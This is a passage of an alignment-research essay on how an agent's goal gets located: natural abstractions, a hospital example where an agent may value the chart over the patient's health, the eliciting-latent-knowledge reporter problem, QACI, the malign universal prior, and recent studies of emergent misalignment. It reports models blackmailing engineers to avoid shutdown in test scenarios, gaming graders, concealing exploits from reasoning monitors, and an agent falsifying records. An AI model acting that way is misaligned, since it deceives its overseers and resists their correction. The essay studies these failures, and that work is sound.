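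That preference is compatible with valuing natural abstractions if the abstractions summarize enough of the world. The user's experiences are the same whether a friend is real or simulated, so "apparent friend" is the best available summary of those experiences alone. But a real friendship also leaves records in the friend's memory and in other people's lives, which a wider summary would include. As with the pointers problem, the goal has to refer to the world beyond the person's own evidence.

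### Moral words

Moral terms may not have a single referent. Two people can agree on every effect of a tax and still disagree about whether it is fair, perhaps because one thinks of fairness as equal shares and the other as shares in proportion to work. Each idea could be a good abstraction. The translation theorem for natural latents doesn't help choose between them, since the two people make the same predictions.

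*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open whether "good" is a natural abstraction or only a convergent one. Some people believe Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, acquired a fairly general concept of goodness from its training. If the concept is natural, other systems that learn from human data should arrive at it too, and it should hold up in unfamiliar cases. If it is convergent only within a narrow range of designs and training methods, the model's concept could agree with ours in many cases and then diverge, as the classifier's concept of an apple did.

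In the replies, one commenter guesses that different kinds of agents would not reliably converge on the human idea of "good", but allows that it might be natural for a system trying to predict humans. Another argues that human morality is an adaptation to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so it could be common to all human cultures and still be foreign to intelligent creatures that lived like ants. A third objects that this argument is about instincts rather than concepts. People understand both egoism and altruism, although they are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists. An intelligent ant might similarly understand human goodness very well without wanting to be good.

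### Values made from natural parts

The third reply separates understanding a concept from caring about it. A person can also value natural abstractions without their values as a whole being a natural abstraction. Their goal might combine happiness, friendship, knowledge and other natural abstractions in proportions peculiar to them. *Natural Abstractions* similarly says that even if human values as a whole are not a natural abstraction, it would help if AI systems had simple internal representations of the many human concepts those values involve.

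A description of a goal still has to specify the proportions of its components. Suppose a goal has ten components, chosen from a library of a million natural abstractions, and each gets one of 100 possible weights. Choosing a component takes about 20 bits and choosing its weight takes about 7, so the whole list takes roughly 270 bits, even if specifying the library takes none. Leaving out one component could make the goal up to 100 million times more probable under the universal prior. A goal made entirely of natural abstractions can therefore be much harder to locate than any one of them.

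Being a natural abstraction, as hydrogen is, doesn't by itself make something worth valuing. A doctor who wants to relieve pain and a torturer who wants to cause it both need an accurate concept of pain, and they can use exactly the same one.

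## What an agent guided by locating cost would pursue

Suppose a hospital gives an agent thousands of past cases, each labelled "healthy" or "not healthy", and the agent has to work out from them what to bring about. In nearly every case, the chart matches the patient's condition, so the labels could refer to at least two things: the patient's health and the entry in the chart. The entry is a proxy for health, because anyone with access to the chart can type "healthy" without curing the patient.

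### A patient and a chart

Suppose the shortest program that finds the chart entry in the agent's physical model is 30 bits shorter than the shortest one that finds health. The universal prior then gives the entry about a billion times as much weight as health.

Only cases with a wrong chart can change this ratio. If labels are again 99 per cent reliable, each such case whose label follows the patient's real condition favours health by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Four of these cases are too few to put health ahead, but five put it ahead by about nine to one. If charts are wrong 1 per cent of the time, 500 random cases should contain about five with a wrong chart. If the gap were 200 bits, health would need 31 such cases to overtake it.

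This assumes that the person who labels the cases knows when a chart is wrong. Suppose a doctor labels 10,000 cases, 100 of which have a wrong chart. The doctor examines ten of those patients and relies on the chart for the other 90. The candidates then compare as follows:

| Candidate referent | Labels it gets wrong | Equivalent extra length |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is healthy | 90 | 597 bits |
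| The chart lists the patient as healthy | 10 | 66 bits |
| The doctor believes the patient is healthy | 0 | 0 bits |

The chart now outweighs health unless the program for health is about 530 bits shorter than the program for the chart. The doctor's belief fits every label, including the mistaken ones. A program for that belief has to include a model of the doctor, but the belief still outweighs health unless its program is about 600 bits longer than the one for health. Further labels from the same doctor increase that margin.

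Nobody has written any of these programs, and the chart need not have the shortest one. A program that locates the chart has to recognise ink or computer memory, interpret a human language and match the chart to the patient. If it has to locate the patient first, it could easily be longer than a program for health. But an agent's own inputs are nearly always easy to locate. An agent that predicts its observations already has a program that extracts them from the world, like the locating programs in Hutter's theories. If its goal can reuse that program, specifying "my data feed reads 'healthy'" takes only a few more bits.

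Discarding candidates that nothing else records would exclude oddities such as the particle nearest the centre of mass, but it would still leave the chart entry. Hospitals back up their charts and send copies to insurers, so the entry may be recorded in more places than most facts about the patient's body.

The choice of referent makes little difference while the agent only labels cases. It matters once the agent can write in the chart, because typing a word takes seconds rather than the weeks needed to cure pneumonia.

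### The reporter problem

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on a general version of this problem. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security cameras will show. A second part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

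Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter outputs "no" and the second outputs "yes". But the photograph would also fool the people who provide the training answers, so they can't supply the label that would distinguish the two reporters.

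A preference for short programs doesn't reliably favour the translator. The translator's length depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents the vault as fields, the translator must contain a detector for diamonds in a model of physics. The imitator needs the camera images, which the predictor already produces, and a model of human reasoning, which need not get longer as the predictor improves. Limiting the running time has a similar weakness, because translating the state of an enormous predictor could take more steps than imitating a person.

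In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find, without using labels, what a language model treats as true. They searched its internal activity for a quantity whose values for a statement and its negation add up to one, as probabilities do. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features pass this test. When the text mentioned a character's opinion, for example, the method could pick out the opinion instead of the truth.

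More recent tools describe a model's internal state in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one from December 2025, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* covers a later tool, the NLA, which gets models to report on their own internals without labelled answers. It recommends using the NLA to generate hypotheses that auditors then check by other means. This is useful progress, but the reporter problem concerns the cases where no other check is available.

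Problems that are easy to measure have proved easier to solve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception, that have public benchmarks. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The paper still classes the reporter problem, usually called eliciting a model's latent knowledge, among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

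### Locating a file in a simulated universe

Leake and Persson's scheme, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), searches a simulated universe for particular files. It locates only data and leaves the values to a person, so it doesn't have to locate health, diamonds or anything else of value.

The person generates a very large random file on a computer and reads it immediately. If it contains only noise, as it will in reality, nothing more happens. If it contained a question, the person would spend about a week on it and save an answer in another file. The AI has to work out what that answer would have been if the random file had contained a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. It then picks an action with a high score. The person can also use the answer to request further rounds, so that simulated versions of the person can pass notes to each other.

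To replace the file, the scheme first has to find it. It uses one program to extract the file and another to rebuild the world around a different file. A pair of programs gets more weight if the two have a short joint description, if they run quickly, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original. The first program also passes the second a description of the rest of the world, whose length does not reduce the weight. Among the world states in which a pair works, the scheme keeps only the one closest in time.

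Simplicity is well suited to this search for two reasons that don't apply to health or friendship. First, finding the file takes a far shorter program than storing it. A random one-gigabyte file contains 8 billion bits, so a program that stored it would be about that long. A program that found it would need fewer than a thousand bits for even the most precise cosmic address, and perhaps a million more to decode a laptop's memory. Second, the file is so long that practically nothing else in the universe will match it by chance.

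The answer is harder to find, because nobody knows its content in advance. As Leake points out in a companion dialogue, a plain search would return whichever data were easiest to find, whether or not they were an answer. The person therefore adds a cryptographic signature, which must require more computation than the AI or any of the locating programs can do. Once the search has located the question, the scheme rescales the weights of the possible answers to add up to one, so that a hard-to-find answer doesn't count against the world that contains it.

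Leake distinguishes two ways the search can go wrong. In a naive mislocation, a program finds matching data in the wrong place, such as a copy that formed by chance, or inserts the new question in a way that garbles the result. Leake hopes that these errors will only add noise, since the scheme takes a weighted average of the scoring functions from all locations. Some naive errors are harmless. If a program replaces a backup copy that nobody reads, the person never sees the question, so there is no signed answer to include in the average.

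An adversarial mislocation is more serious. Another agent, such as a later AI or an alien civilisation, could fill its part of the universe with signed fakes that serve its own goals. If a trillion fakes were as easy to find as the real answer, the real one would get about a trillionth of the weight. The other agent could also make the fakes easier to find by placing them beside conspicuous landmarks. If this shortened each fake's locating program by 20 bits, the fakes' weight relative to the real answer would grow by another factor of about a million.

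The remedy is to count only question-and-answer intervals that come before the first instance of the AI. The scheme places the question between two large collections of data, one produced before the random file and the other after it but before the AI's launch. These might include a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code. The search requires the second collection to come after the question. It also favours the closest match in time, so a person's answer within the week outranks anything an AI might write centuries later.

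This is a good defence against fakes that the AI or its successors make after launch. An older civilisation would have to produce the random file before anyone on Earth generated it. Leake worries that quantum mechanics might make this possible if every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, because a civilisation that generates random files would then match the right one somewhere. But selecting that branch should take about as many bits as the file contains, so the forgery should gain nothing as long as smaller branches get proportionally less weight. Leake leaves open a gap that looks more troubling. The altered question starts a new history, in which somebody could launch a dangerous AI before the week is over. That AI's fakes would be close in time to the question and might pass every test.

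### Agents inside the universal prior

Conspicuous fakes could also mislead an agent that only wants to make predictions. Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", because some short programs generate universes with intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants might realise that predictors elsewhere rely on this prior, and might then place data where a short program would locate it. The data would match everything a predictor had seen so far, then change at an important decision in a way that benefits the inhabitants.

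Christiano compares two explanations of the same observations. One generates our universe and extracts the images from a certain camera. The other generates the inhabitants' universe and extracts data from somewhere conspicuous, such as the highest-energy events in its history. He supposes, for illustration, that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all locating programs read the camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the high-energy events. If the two world programs are equally long, the second explanation starts 400 bits ahead. The inhabitants must choose one predictor to imitate out of 10³⁰, which reduces that lead by about 100 bits. A 1 per cent chance that they make the attempt at all would reduce it by another 7, leaving more than 290 bits.

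One critic objects that the inhabitants can't know which rule a program uses to read their universe, since they never see its output. If the output depends on 80 instructions, each with three equally likely settings, they face about 127 bits of uncertainty that intelligence can't reduce. Christiano replies that they can ignore the many rules that produce only noise, and can write the same data in several forms at once, such as clumps of matter the size of stars and a quadrillion cameras. This is a reasonable reply, but the conclusion still depends on the relative weights of the two kinds of locating program, and nobody knows how to calculate those weights.

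Simulating a civilisation for billions of years would exceed any realistic limit on running time, but so would simulating our own universe up to the moment when the camera takes its picture. A real predictor has to estimate what such programs would output without running them, and an argument about simulators could influence those estimates.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, an essay on Christiano's argument, therefore makes the argument without the universal prior. In its main example, humanity asks a superintelligent predictor whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. The predictor reasons that simulated copies of itself probably far outnumber the original, and that their makers would want to influence decisions like this one. It concludes that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward surrender, so it predicts that surrender will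 turn out well.

The essay's main diagnosis is that people asked for a probability when they cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulated predictors for each original one, but the original's advice affects a trillion times as much as each simulated predictor's. The original case should count a million times as much as all the simulated cases together, even though the predictor is almost certainly in a simulation. This correction makes sense for anyone who cares mainly about the overall outcome, but it requires a way to measure how much each world matters.

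Description length seems as poor a choice for that measure as it was for Carlsmith's identical Joes. The essay calls the idea "very wacky" and includes a friend's remark that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls. It also says that this probably won't matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term.

### Evidence from trained models

Artificial neural networks provide some evidence about which referents are easy to learn, but their training only resembles a preference for short programs. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and the result depends on the starting model, the data and the rewards, so program length alone wouldn't predict it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which of these pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which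 a model learns from rewards.

The closest parallel is emergent misalignment, in which a model further trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated topics. In work from 2025 and 2026, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that models learn this broad misbehaviour more easily than the narrow kind. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. The broad solution also fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model. This resembles the advantage a simple rule has over the same rule with an exception.

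Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid the broad solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign the misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to the lengths of the responses in the training data. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. The models had apparently responded to length, which is very easy to detect and has nothing to do with good behaviour.

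Good behaviour seems to spread less readily. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often affect only narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, however, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

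A general preference for broad rules would not explain why bad lessons spread and good ones often don't. The model's existing contents may determine which lesson is simpler, just as K(x|y) depends on y. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict its later alignment scores in some detail. That result fits this explanation but also fits others.

In a small Google training run, a model's written reasoning came to look better while its behaviour got worse. A penalty for exploiting flaws in the task was accidentally applied to the reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to such exploits became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of them in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of exploits that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar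 run that hid the reasoning from the grader, such mentions stayed roughly constant, according to a passage of the report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. This suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its exploits.

Some models also seem to take the grader into account. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A system that wanted a good grade would behave this way, but one that wanted several things at once might too. Cheating rates vary widely between models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some developers have evidently reduced whatever effect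 proxies have on ordinary tasks.

### Ruling out the proxy

Five good examples were enough to overcome the chart's 30-bit advantage, so a hospital should look for patients whose charts are wrong and examine those patients carefully. Adding thousands of ordinary cases would not help. But correct labels may not be enough for a neural network. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model learned to exploit tests even though its training data contained no mislabelled answers. Half of the reasoning traces in the data mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests. The model could have learned from this reasoning as well as from the answers.

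Replacing bad examples can also be more effective than removing them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Dropping certain small sets of prompts from its training data removed neither behaviour, but having a different model write the responses to those prompts removed both. In the chart example, deleting a case removes evidence for the proxy but leaves its initial advantage in place, while correcting the label adds evidence against the proxy.

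Another remedy uses causal order, since curing the patient usually changes the chart but editing the chart doesn't change the patient. An agent could therefore reject any candidate that changes when someone edits the chart, which rules out both the chart entry and the belief of a doctor who relies on it. Many causes of health, such as the absence of an infection, would pass this test, but they should fit the labels less well than health does. The agent would still need to locate the chart, predict the effects of editing it, and know about every other record that the labels might have followed. QACI uses causal order differently, by tying the goal to an answer from before the AI existed, so the AI can't tamper with the answer, but any mistakes in it remain.

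If the agent started with human concepts, the medical record would have less of an advantage over health. With a library of ready-made detectors, "health" and "medical record" take the same number of bits to select, so the 30-bit gap disappears, and a single example that separates the two makes health 99 times as likely as the record. But if the detectors come from human judgements, the one for health may detect what people would judge to be healthy rather than health itself, which is the reporter problem again.

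An agent that is uncertain which referent is right can also weigh several. Suppose it gives health a weight of 0.9 and the chart 0.1, and treatment works 60 per cent of the time. Treating the patient has an expected score of 0.6, since a cured patient also gets a good chart, while editing the chart scores only 0.1. Doing both scores 0.64, so the agent treats the patient and falsifies the chart. This is much better than neglecting the patient, but it leaves the hospital with records it can't trust.

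Even this result requires a limit on the scores. If the agent values the number of charts marked "healthy" and can create a trillion of them, a weight of 0.1 makes forgery more attractive than any treatment. The weights also have to be reasonable, because at a billion to one in favour of the chart, averaging makes almost no difference. One could instead require the agent to do acceptably well under every referent with a weight of at least one in ten billion, which would include health. But up to ten billion candidates could qualify, and every available action might be unacceptable under some of them.

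Uncertainty is more useful if the agent can ask for help. When health and the chart favour different actions, the agent can request an examination of that patient, and one reliable result changes the odds by a factor of 99. An agent convinced that the chart is its goal would have little reason to ask.
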